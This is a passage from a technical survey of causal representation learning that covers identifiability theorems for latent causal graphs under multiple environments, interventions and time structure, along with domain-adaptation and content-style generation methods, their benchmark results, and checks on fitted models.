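In general, a variable can mix with any direct cause that also directly causes all of the variable's effects. Jin and Syrgkanis call these causes the surrounding set. If salt also damaged the kidneys directly, z_1 would be a surrounding cause of z_2, and the analyst could no longer separate blood pressure from salt intake. They prove that the graph can be recovered exactly, and each variable can be recovered up to mixing with its surrounding causes. They also prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable, because every model that meets their conditions has an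 alternative in which the mixing occurs.

Two environments are enough for the chain, because no variable has more than one direct cause. For n variables, n environments always suffice if the link strengths vary in general position. If each environment changed only one variable's mechanism, the worst-case number would grow as n². Sparse changes help to choose among graphs of observed variables, but they are therefore an inefficient way to recover latent variables in this setting.

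In simulations with 5, 8 and 10 variables and an equal number of environments, the algorithm of Jin and Syrgkanis recovered the exact graph in about 80% of the random models. The median error in the variables was below 1%, not counting the unavoidable mixing. The results were sensitive to the threshold for deciding whether a set of estimated vectors spans a plane or only a line, which is hard to judge from a finite sample.

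### Nonlinear mixing

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, allow any smooth invertible mixing function and any mechanisms. Their proof extends the argument that gave 2n_s + 1 domains for independent components. That argument differentiated the log-ratio between two domains with respect to two estimated components. With dependent components, the log-density is no longer a sum of one term per component, and each linked pair z_i and z_j adds the term

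(∂²d/∂z_i∂z_j) · [ (∂z_i/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_j/∂ẑ_l) + (∂z_j/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_l) ],

where d is the change in the joint log-density from the base domain. Here two variables are linked if they remain dependent when we hold all the others fixed. With m linked pairs there are 2n + m unknowns, so 2n + m + 1 suitable domains force them all to be zero. The hospital chain has three variables and two links, which makes nine domains.

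The equations apply only to pairs ẑ_k and ẑ_l that the fitted model leaves unlinked. A model that links every pair would therefore fit without satisfying any of them, so the analyst chooses a model with as few links as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that this model has the same network of links as the true model, up to relabelling.

When latent components depend on one another, each estimate is a function of one true variable and possibly of its intimate neighbours, which are the neighbours linked to all its other neighbours. In the chain, z_2 has two neighbours that are not linked to each other, so its estimate depends on z_2 alone. The only neighbour of z_1 and z_3 is z_2, so their estimates may each depend on z_2 as well. If instead salt and stress both caused high blood pressure, all three variables would be linked, because two causes become dependent once we fix their common effect.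 Each estimate could then depend on all three variables.

A larger graph does not necessarily make identification worse. In one example, five variables have the links 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. Variables 2 and 4 have the most neighbours, yet they are the ones the theorem shows can be recovered individually, from 16 domains.

The causal links between the latent variables must change across domains here too. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, no set of independent components can fit the data if the true variables are causally linked. But if only the noise changes and the causal functions stay fixed, the noise terms are independent components that fit the data. The conditions therefore fail for the two hospitals and for any number of similar ones.

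The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not require every mechanism to change in every domain. For the chain, one domain may change only the mechanism of z_2 and another only that of z_3, but both must change in enough different ways over the whole collection of domains. This requirement would fail if the link between salt and blood pressure were the same everywhere, because the corresponding derivative of d would always be zero. Zhang and colleagues leave the case in which only some relations change to future work. The minimal change principle favours this case, so their theorem complements the results for partly changing components instead of generalising them.

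The network of links does not show the direction of causation. The chain, its reverse and the fork all have the same network. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, recover the directions by assuming that each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. A variable without effects then appears in the log-density only through

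−(z_i − f_i(causes))² / 2σ_i²,

whose second derivative with respect to z_i is a constant. Its third derivatives are therefore zero. For a variable that has effects, they generally are not, provided the functions are nonlinear. The analyst can thus find a variable without effects, read off its causes from the network, set it aside and repeat the step with the others.

This yields the full graph, and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding causes, as in the linear case. For the chain, the extra derivatives raise the number of domains needed from 9 to 14. The causal functions cannot be linear in all the environments, since every third derivative would then vanish. Simulations support both theorems, but only with three or four latent variables, which is a small test of methods meant for images. For a chain of ten variables, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires 30 domains.

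### What interventions add

An intervention is a deliberate change to a mechanism. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when a trial assigns salt intake at random. A soft intervention changes the mechanism, but the variable still depends on its causes. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity without switching it off.

Interventions on one variable at a time reduce the number of unknowns. If a group of environments differs only in the mechanism of z_3, every other factor of the joint density cancels in the log-ratio between environments, which depends only on z_3 and its direct causes. With enough such environments, first derivatives identify those variables as a block, and comparing the blocks of different groups separates them further. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this identifies the graph, and the variables up to mixing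 with surrounding causes, for any smooth mixing function and any form of causal link. Soft interventions cannot remove this remaining mixing, because v_3 = z_2 + z_3 has a mechanism that depends on z_2, and a soft intervention on z_3 cannot be distinguished from one on v_3.

A hard intervention on z_3 rules out v_3 as the true variable. The intervention makes z_3 independent of z_2, but v_3 = z_2 + z_3 still has a covariance of 2 with z_2 in hospital 0. If v_3 were the true variable, a hard intervention on it would have removed that covariance. The analyst has to know that the interventions are hard, because v_3 with a soft intervention would otherwise fit just as well. Jin and Syrgkanis note that earlier work recovered every variable individually from two hard interventions on each.

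The analyst also has to know which environments target the same variable. This is a strange requirement when the variables are still hidden, and Ng and colleagues prove that it amounts to knowing the targets, up to relabelling. Some results avoid this requirement by assuming linear mixing. Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, summarise one for hard interventions that target several unknown variables at once. It requires linearly independent rows in a table that has a row for each variable and a column for each intervention, with 1 marking a target and 0 otherwise.

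Interventions on {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet this condition. The four drugs from the previous section do not, although they satisfy the graphical criterion for mechanism sparsity. Each drug affects exactly one of vision and attention and exactly one of hearing and movement, so the vision and attention rows have the same sum as the hearing and movement rows.

### What the past adds

In a time series, past values of the latent variables provide variation that a set of separate domains lacks, which can make up for causal links that never change. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) studies a model in which each variable depends on its own noise, on past values, and on other variables at the same time step. Links within a time step represent effects faster than the sampling rate. The causal functions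 and the mixing function stay fixed, and only the noise distributions change with an observed label, such as the season or the environment.

Without time structure, the variables could not be identified in this case, because the noise terms would fit the data equally well. With time structure, the effect of a change in the noise on the density of z_t can depend on the previous state, so each combination of a label and a past state can give a new equation. The theorem requires 2n + m such equations, where m now counts links within a time step, but the same label can supply several of them. It also requires that whenever an estimate could mix a variable with an intimate neighbour, some past or future variable is linked to the variable but not to the neighbour. This condition removes the remaining mixing, so the analyst recovers each variable individually, along with the direction of every link.

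This works only if the past interacts with the noise. Suppose blood pressure today (z_2) equals salt intake today (z_1), plus half of yesterday's blood pressure, plus noise. Then z_2 − z_1 depends only on the past and the noise, and could replace z_2 in a model without same-day links. The theorem excludes all cases in which the noise is a function of the present plus a function of the past, including every linear model with links within a time step. In simulations by Yamada and colleagues, the method was worse at finding such links when the dynamics were linear.

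On data with nonlinear dynamics, five latent variables, and 256 environments of 256 samples each, the algorithm had an MCC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the best earlier method. Its F1 score, which combines the share of estimated links that are real with the share of real links found, was 0.95 for links within time steps and 0.98 for links between them. A second version of the algorithm, for labels that vary continuously, had an MCC similar to the first version's on the same data, but an F1 of only 0.70 for links within time steps.

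On real data, Yamada and colleagues could test only forecasting. They trained their method on data from people walking slowly and fast on a treadmill, then predicted marker positions at a comfortable speed. At 1.92 seconds ahead, the average error was 107 mm, compared with 113 mm for the best competitor. On humidity, their method had the lowest forecasting error in five of eight regions, but a standard autoencoder that ignores both labels and causal links beat it in two of the other three. Better forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the method found the true variables.

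### Two environments in continuous time

If the analyst can follow the latent process almost continuously, two environments are enough even with nonlinear mixing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, model the variables by a stochastic differential equation,

dz = f(z) dt + G_e dW,

where the drift f describes the regular motion and G_e dW adds random shocks. The drift is the same in both environments, and the size of the shocks differs. Their motivating example is a bridge, whose structure stays the same while wind and traffic shake it by different amounts.

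Over a very short time, the shocks dominate the drift. They have a covariance proportional to a diagonal matrix Λ_e, which does not depend on the state. Suppose an alternative model has components ẑ = h(z) with diagonal shock covariances Λ̂_e, and let J be the Jacobian of h. Since a smooth map acts on small steps like its Jacobian,

JΛ_eJᵀ = Λ̂_e

at every point and in both environments. This is the equation behind joint diagonalisation, with J in place of a mixing matrix. If the ratio of shock variances between the environments is different for every component, each row and each column of J has exactly one nonzero entry. The size of that entry follows from Λ_e and Λ̂_e, so it is the same everywhere, and its sign cannot jump. The map h can therefore only reorder, rescale and shift the components.

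The result also determines which variables influence which others through the drift, and these influences may form loops, as in the regulation of blood pressure. It does not require sparsity. As in the linear case, at most one component may have shocks of the same size in both environments.

This approach requires a strict model of the noise. If the shocks to two components are correlated, or if their size depends on the state, the equation above no longer holds in this form. The data must also be sampled often enough for the shocks to dominate the drift between samples, which is realistic for sensors on a bridge but not for yearly hospital records.

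### Mechanisms that drift

The methods above compare domains with separate labels, but mechanisms can also change gradually, as when a person speeds up from walking to running. Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, treat every intermediate mechanism as a mixture of K basic ones. The latent variables follow

z_t = σ(W(t)z_{t−1}) + noise, with W(t) = α_1(t)W_1 + … + α_K(t)W_K,

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each component. The weights α_k(t) are non-negative and add up to 1, and each matrix W_k contains the causal influences of one basic mechanism.

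The analyst first trains on labelled data from the K basic mechanisms, which serve as domains. Under a variability condition, this recovers each latent variable up to an increasing or decreasing rescaling. The analyst then uses least squares to estimate the weight on each mechanism in a new, unlabelled recording. If running shifts the expected state relative to walking, and the shift in the recording is about 0.3 times as large in the same direction, the estimated weight on running is about 0.3.

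The method requires the basic mechanisms to shift the state in independent directions. Fan and colleagues show that this can hold for up to n + 1 mechanisms with n latent variables. More mechanisms can work if only a few are active at once. If two mechanisms shift the state in nearly the same direction, the estimated weights become unreliable, even when the model has learned both mechanisms well.

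A single time step is noisy, so the method also relies on the weights changing slowly. For a fixed total amount of change, the noise part of the mean squared error falls as T^(−2/3) with the length T of the recording, so a recording eight times as long cuts it to a quarter. Another part of the error does not shrink with more data. It arises because σ is nonlinear, so a mixture of mechanisms does not shift the state by exactly the mixture of their shifts. This mismatch scales with the square of the difference between the mechanisms, so its contribution to the mean squared error scales with the fourth power of that difference.

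In their experiments, the estimated weights had a correlation of up to 0.99 with the true ones. Without the restriction to proper mixtures, the correlation on unfamiliar transitions was slightly higher (0.971 against 0.956), but 18% of the estimated values were negative and so had no physical meaning. The restriction is a disadvantage when a recording contains a mechanism that the training data lack. For example, a limp would be represented as some blend of walking and running.

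## Learning the model from data, and how well it works

The nonlinear theorems assume a model that already matches the data in every domain. To find one, an analyst has to choose neural networks, a loss function and the sizes of the two blocks, then run an optimization that can end in a poor solution. Researchers have mostly built methods for fitting these models to classify images from a domain without labels, or to generate images while varying content and style separately.

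### One flow per domain

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled data from several source domains and unlabelled data from a target domain to predict the target's labels. For example, the sources might be photographs, cartoons and paintings of animals, and the target unlabelled sketches. Kong and colleagues designed iMSDA (identifiable multi-source domain adaptation) for this task.

Their model adds two assumptions to the general one. Each changing component is a domain-specific version of a component with a fixed distribution:

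z_s = f_u(z̃_s),

where f_u is a monotonic function that acts on each coordinate separately. The label depends only on z_c and z̃_s, so a classifier that takes these as inputs should work in every domain, including the target.

In effect, f_u matches percentiles. Suppose brightness has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in photographs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in sketches. If z̃ is a standard Gaussian, brightness is z̃ in photographs and 3 + 2z̃ in sketches, so a sketch with brightness 5 corresponds to a photograph with brightness 1. But 3 − 2z̃ has the same distribution, so we can't tell from unlabelled sketches which function is right. The model also assumes that each class makes up the same share of every domain. Suppose images of dogs are bright, and dogs appear in half the sketches but only a tenth of the photographs. Matching percentiles then pairs the wrong images.

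For each sample, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. An encoder computes a mean and a variance for each of the n latent coordinates, then draws ẑ from the Gaussian they define.
2. A decoder, which plays the role of g, reconstructs the observation from ẑ as x̂.
3. The algorithm splits ẑ into ẑ_c and ẑ_s and passes ẑ_s through the inverse of its domain's flow, which gives an estimate of z̃_s. A flow is a neural network with an exact inverse and an easily computed Jacobian determinant.
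4. A classifier predicts the label from ẑ_c and the estimate of z̃_s.

The loss has three terms:

L = L_cls + α_1 L_ent + α_2 L_VAE.

The last term is the loss of a variational autoencoder,

L_VAE = ½|x − x̂|² + β · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for (z_c, z̃_s) and independent standard Gaussians. This term carries the assumptions of the theory. The reconstruction error makes ẑ keep the information in x, and the divergence favours independent coordinates. Only ẑ_s passes through a domain-specific flow, so it can change its distribution between domains without raising D, but ẑ_c cannot.

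L_cls is the usual classification loss on the labelled source images. L_ent is the average entropy of the predicted class probabilities on target images, which is low when the classifier is confident. For two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33. Minimising L_ent tends to move class boundaries away from dense clusters of target images, but it also makes wrong predictions more confident. Earlier adaptation methods also used L_ent, which does not depend on identifying latent components.

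### Labels as a second source of change

In their 2023 paper on subspace identification, Li and colleagues drop the monotonic functions and let class frequencies differ between domains. They divide the latent components into four groups, with examples from DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles:

| Group | Changes with domain | Changes with label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 | yes | no | drawing style |
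| z_2 | yes | yes | digits on clocks and telephones |
| z_3 | no | yes | what makes something a bicycle |
| z_4 | no | no | background common to all domains |

The proof intersects the sets of variables that change, as the theorems for sparse changes do. Among images with the same label, only z_1 and z_2 change between domains. Within one domain, only z_2 and z_3 change between labels. Both sets contain z_2, so it can be recovered separately from the others.

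The identifiability result requires one more combination of domain and label than there are components in z_1, z_2 and z_3. Four domains and seven classes give 28 combinations, but z_1 has the same distribution for every label, so extra classes add no information about it, and four domains can cover at most three of its components. For z_4, the result relies on the domain variability condition, which continuous components cannot satisfy.

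The Subspace Identification Guarantee model (SIG) starts from a network pre-trained on images. It encodes and reconstructs that network's features instead of the pixels, so it cannot recover anything that the pre-trained network discards. The classifier receives z_2, z_3 and the domain. Besides the classification and autoencoder losses, SIG has an alignment loss that, for each class, pulls together the average ẑ_3 of the source and target domains.

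Since the target has no labels, the alignment loss uses the classifier's own predictions. SIG weights each class by its estimated frequency in the target and by 1 + exp(−H), where H measures the uncertainty of the predictions for that class. The second factor lies between 1 and 2, so uncertainty can reduce a class's weight by at most half.

### Simulations with known components

The simulation by Kong and colleagues discussed earlier, with two invariant and two changing Gaussian components, was a test of iMSDA. The table gives the average over three random seeds and the spread between them:

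| Domains | MCC, changing components | R², invariant block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.74 ± 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.90 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.91 ± 0.09 | 0.85 ± 0.06 |

More domains clearly help, but the method may not have separated the two changing components. The paper describes them as draws from N(μ_u, σ_u²I), which gives both the same variance within a domain. If the code also did this, any rotation of the pair is another pair of independent Gaussians with equal variances in every domain, and no number of domains can separate them. Rotating two uncorrelated components of equal variance by a random angle would still give a high average MCC of 0.90, the average of cos θ between 0 and 45 degrees.

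A scatter plot of one run with nine domains shows each true changing component matching a single estimate, so the code may have drawn separate variances after all. If so, the theorem applies with five or more domains.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation by drawing the changing components from mixtures of Gaussians. The simulation has two changing components, two unchanging components and a binary label. With five, six or eight domains, the MCC was about 0.90 and accuracy on the target domain was 99.8%. With three or four, the MCC was 0.81 to 0.85 and accuracy was 87% to 92%, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points. With two, the MCC was 0.62 and accuracy was 60%, not far above chance.

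These thresholds fit the theory, in which five domains suffice to identify single components and three suffice to identify the block. The large spread at three and four domains suggests that some sets of domains do not vary enough, even when their number is sufficient. Classification accuracy was the same at five and eight domains and close to perfect while the MCC was still 0.90, so a classifier can be accurate without fully separated components.

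### Accuracy on image benchmarks

The main benchmarks for iMSDA were PACS and Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects that also has four domains (art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs). Researchers treat each domain in turn as the target and average the four accuracies. Kong and colleagues also removed the terms of the loss one at a time:

| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
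|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 82.11% | 67.20% |
| Classification and entropy losses | 92.01% | 75.77% |
| Full iMSDA | 93.48% | 76.19% |
| Best earlier method in their comparison | 91.25% | 74.11% |
| SIG, one year later | 93.9% | 77.8% |

The full method scored highest in 2022, but the classification and entropy losses alone also beat the earlier methods. The entropy loss accounted for 9.9 of the 11.4 points gained on PACS and 8.6 of the 9.0 on Office-Home. The latent variable model added the remaining 1.5 and 0.4. Most of its benefit on PACS came from cartoons, where accuracy rose from 89.0% to 92.5%. On Office-Home's clip art, it lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 61.4%.

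The theorem cannot explain even this small gain, because PACS and Office-Home each have only four domains, too few for n_s = 4. The block result would not help iMSDA even with a fifth domain, because iMSDA's flows act on each coordinate separately and so rely on recovering single components.

SIG's lead has similar problems. On DomainNet it scored 53.0%, against 47.5% for iMSDA and 51.3% for the best competitor, which had no identifiability theory. But for this dataset Li and colleagues added a cross-attention module and an alignment loss from another method. Removing SIG's losses one at a time on Office-Home showed that both the class alignment and the autoencoder helped. The class alignment loss works directly on class averages, so its contribution is not evidence that the latent components are correct.

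These scores date from the early 2020s. Both methods used ResNet, a 2016 image-recognition design much smaller than current image models. A higher score from a larger network would not show better identification, because benchmark images have no known latent components to compare with the estimates.

### Generating images with a separate content and style

To generate images, Shrestha and Fu use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One network, shared by all domains, maps Gaussian noise to ẑ_c. Each domain also has its own network that maps separate noise to ẑ_s, and a shared generator combines ẑ_c and ẑ_s into an image. This makes ẑ_c and ẑ_s independent by construction, so training only needs to match the distribution of generated images to that of real ones.

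They deliberately allowed more coordinates than needed, 384 for content and 128 for style, and penalized the size of the style coordinates so that unneeded ones shrink to zero. They tested this on AFHQ, a set of animal faces in three domains (cats, dogs and wild animals), where content is roughly the pose and style the breed. Without the penalty, different samples of ẑ_c gave almost the same pose, because the style coordinates were controlling pose too. With the penalty, both pose and breed varied.

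Timilsina and colleagues kept this design and changed two things. They let content and style share a few noise coordinates, which makes the blocks dependent. They also added a penalty for their assumption that content and style move the image in perpendicular directions:

L_orth = ‖J_sᵀJ_c‖² / (‖J_c‖² ‖J_s‖² + ε).

Here J_c and J_s are the parts of the generator's Jacobian for ẑ_c and ẑ_s, the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ε is a tiny constant. The penalty is 0 when all the directions are perpendicular and never exceeds 1. Dividing by the sizes of the two Jacobians stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking them.

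Computing the Jacobians exactly would be far too slow. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and each would need its own backward pass through the generator. Timilsina and colleagues instead draw a random vector v with one independent standard Gaussian entry per output. A single backward pass through the weighted sum vᵀĝ(ẑ) gives both J_cᵀv and J_sᵀv. Since the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix,

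E[(J_sᵀv)(J_cᵀv)ᵀ] = J_sᵀJ_c and E|J_cᵀv|² = ‖J_c‖²,

and likewise for J_s. Averaging over a few random vectors, called probes, gives an estimate of each part of the penalty. They used four probes for faces and eight for digits.

The estimate of J_sᵀJ_c is unbiased, but its squared size is not, because random errors do not cancel after squaring. With K probes, the estimated penalty is about 1/K even when the directions are perpendicular. If a single probe supplies both the numerator and the denominator, the two are equal (apart from ε), so the penalty is always 1 and does not help training. With more probes, the extra 1/K is nearly constant and does little harm to training, but it means that a penalty of 0.25 with four probes is not by itself a sign of failure.

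Two scores are standard for the results. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the distributions of real and generated images in the feature space of a recognition network, and lower is better. LPIPS measures how different two images look. Here it compares images with the same ẑ_c and different ẑ_s, so a higher value means more diverse styles. The second dataset is CelebA-HQ, human faces in a male and a female domain:

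| Method | AFHQ, FID | AFHQ, LPIPS | CelebA-HQ, FID | CelebA-HQ, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Fu | 5.2 | 0.400 | 4.6 | 0.263 |
| Timilsina and colleagues, no penalty | 5.3 | 0.408 | 6.0 | 0.247 |
| Timilsina and colleagues, with penalty | 4.4 | 0.445 | 4.3 | 0.339 |

With the penalty, Timilsina and colleagues obtained FIDs of 4.4 and 4.3, the lowest in their comparison. Training for 720,000 iterations on AFHQ took 30.1 hours, slightly longer than the 28.3 hours for the method of Shrestha and Fu.

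Neither FID nor LPIPS measures whether the model has separated content from style. The false model in which attention rotates vision and hearing generates the same distribution of observations as the true one, so the two would have the same FID. A generator that wrongly puts everything into style could get a high LPIPS score, because it would produce very diverse images from one ẑ_c.

LPIPS values are also hard to compare between papers. Shrestha and Fu reported 0.50 on AFHQ and 0.36 on CelebA-HQ for their own method, higher than the figures for either method in the 2026 paper, which they also co-authored. An older GAN scored 0.16 on AFHQ in Shrestha and Fu's paper and 0.34 in the 2026 paper.

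A test with coloured digits is more informative, because the true content and style are known. One domain has coloured digits and the other has coloured backgrounds. The colour depends partly on the digit, so content and style are dependent. With the penalty, a linear regression on ẑ_s predicted the true style with an R² of 0.90, against 0.56 without it and 0.73 for the method of Shrestha and Fu. For content, the scores were 0.77, 0.73 and 0.77 in the same order. The penalty helped mainly with style, as the proof would suggest. These scores measure how much of each block the estimate retains, not whether style has leaked into ẑ_c.

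There are again too few domains for the theorems to apply. Under independence, three domains are enough to recover a block of at most two changing components, and two domains are enough to recover a single changing component. Timilsina and colleagues feed 12 noise coordinates into each style network, six of which are shared with content. If the models do separate pose from breed, it is mostly because of the design of the networks and the penalty.

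### Choosing the dimensions

The analyst does not know in advance how many components there are or how many of them change. Kong and colleagues varied the number of changing components, n_s, on PACS and found accuracies of 92.7% for n_s = 2, 93.5% for n_s = 4 and 92.1% for n_s = 8. They interpret this as a trade-off in which too few changing components cannot represent the differences between domains and too many lose the benefit of minimal change. But the gap between n_s = 2 and n_s = 4 comes almost entirely from sketches, where the results for n_s = 2 varied by three points between runs. On the other three domains, accuracy averages 94.8% for n_s = 2 and 94.9% for n_s = 4.

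This comparison also needs target labels, which a real user would not have. The user could instead hide the labels of one source domain, treat it as the target and choose the settings that work best there.

With U domains, the theorems apply only if n_s is at most (U − 1)/2 to identify single components, or U − 1 to identify a block. A larger n_s requires another assumption, such as the sparse mixing that Li and colleagues combined with domain changes in 2025.

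Timilsina and colleagues' argument that their generator is invertible also requires the correct total dimension n. If n is too small, the model fits poorly because it cannot match the data in every domain. If n is too large, an autoencoder usually leaves some coordinates unused. The encoder gives these coordinates the same standard Gaussian distribution for every x, so they add nothing to the divergence. The analyst can count the coordinates that do contribute and refit with that number.

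### Noise and approximate invariance

The theorems behind iMSDA assume that x = g(z) exactly, but real measurements are noisy. In the autoencoder, the weight β acts as a noise variance, because dividing L_VAE by β gives the standard training objective for a decoder with Gaussian noise of variance β. A large β can erase weak components. In a linear model, the latent code omits every direction in which the data have variance below β. A subtle difference between two scanners could be lost this way even though the model still reconstructs most of the signal.

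Invariance is rarely exact. Suppose the mean of vision differs between two hospitals by 0.05 standard deviations. With 3,200 scans from each, the difference is about twice its standard error. A large enough study will detect almost any deviation, so whether a component counts as invariant depends on the sample size. It is better to decide in advance how large a shift is negligible for the purpose.

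Forcing a slightly changing component to be invariant can mix other changing components into its estimate. Suppose the mean of vision, z_1, is 0.05 higher in the second hospital and the mean of attention, z_3, is 1 higher, with all variances unchanged. The blend z_1 − 0.05z_3 then has the same mean in both hospitals, so a method that only matches distributions would select it over z_1. This error is small, but if the mean of attention differed by only 0.1, the matching blend would be z_1 − 0.5z_3, which is seriously contaminated. Approximate invariance is therefore safest when the changing components change a lot. Requiring ẑ_c and ẑ_s to be independent would penalize both blends.

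### Checks on a fitted model

An analyst can test some of the assumptions on the fitted model. The theorems require generated data to match real data in every domain, so the first step is to compare generated and held-out real data separately for each domain, because a low average error can hide a domain that fits badly. This check is more important for iMSDA than for most methods, because on PACS the weight α_2 on its autoencoder loss was only 0.00005.

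The analyst can next check the variability condition. The fitted flows give the density of each changing component in each domain, and therefore the derivatives used in the condition. The analyst can put these derivatives into a matrix with one row for each domain other than the base, and compute its smallest singular value at many points. A value near zero means that the domains barely determine the solution. This value also depends on the arbitrary units of the estimated components, so the analyst should first rescale each component to the same overall variance.

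To test invariance, the analyst can train a classifier to predict the domain from ẑ_c. If ẑ_c is invariant, the classifier should do no better than chance. This check cannot detect the rotation. A better one is to hold ẑ_c fixed, vary ẑ_s and see whether any known content changes in the generated data. On the coloured digits, the analyst could use a separate digit classifier to count how often the digit changes along with the colour. A few paired samples, such as twenty patients scanned in both hospitals, may be too few for training, but they are enough to check whether ẑ_c agrees between the two scans.

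Refitting the model from different random seeds is an easier check. If the components are identifiable, runs that fit equally well should recover the same components, apart from their order and scale, so a low MCC between runs means that identification or the search has failed. A high MCC is weaker evidence of success, because networks of the same design can converge on the same wrong solution.

The analyst can simulate new data from the fitted model, with the same number of domains and samples as the real dataset, and run the whole procedure on it. Because the true components of the simulated data are known, the analyst can compute the MCC and R² and compare them with those of a random estimate. If the procedure cannot recover these components, the real dataset is too small or its domains are too similar for this method.
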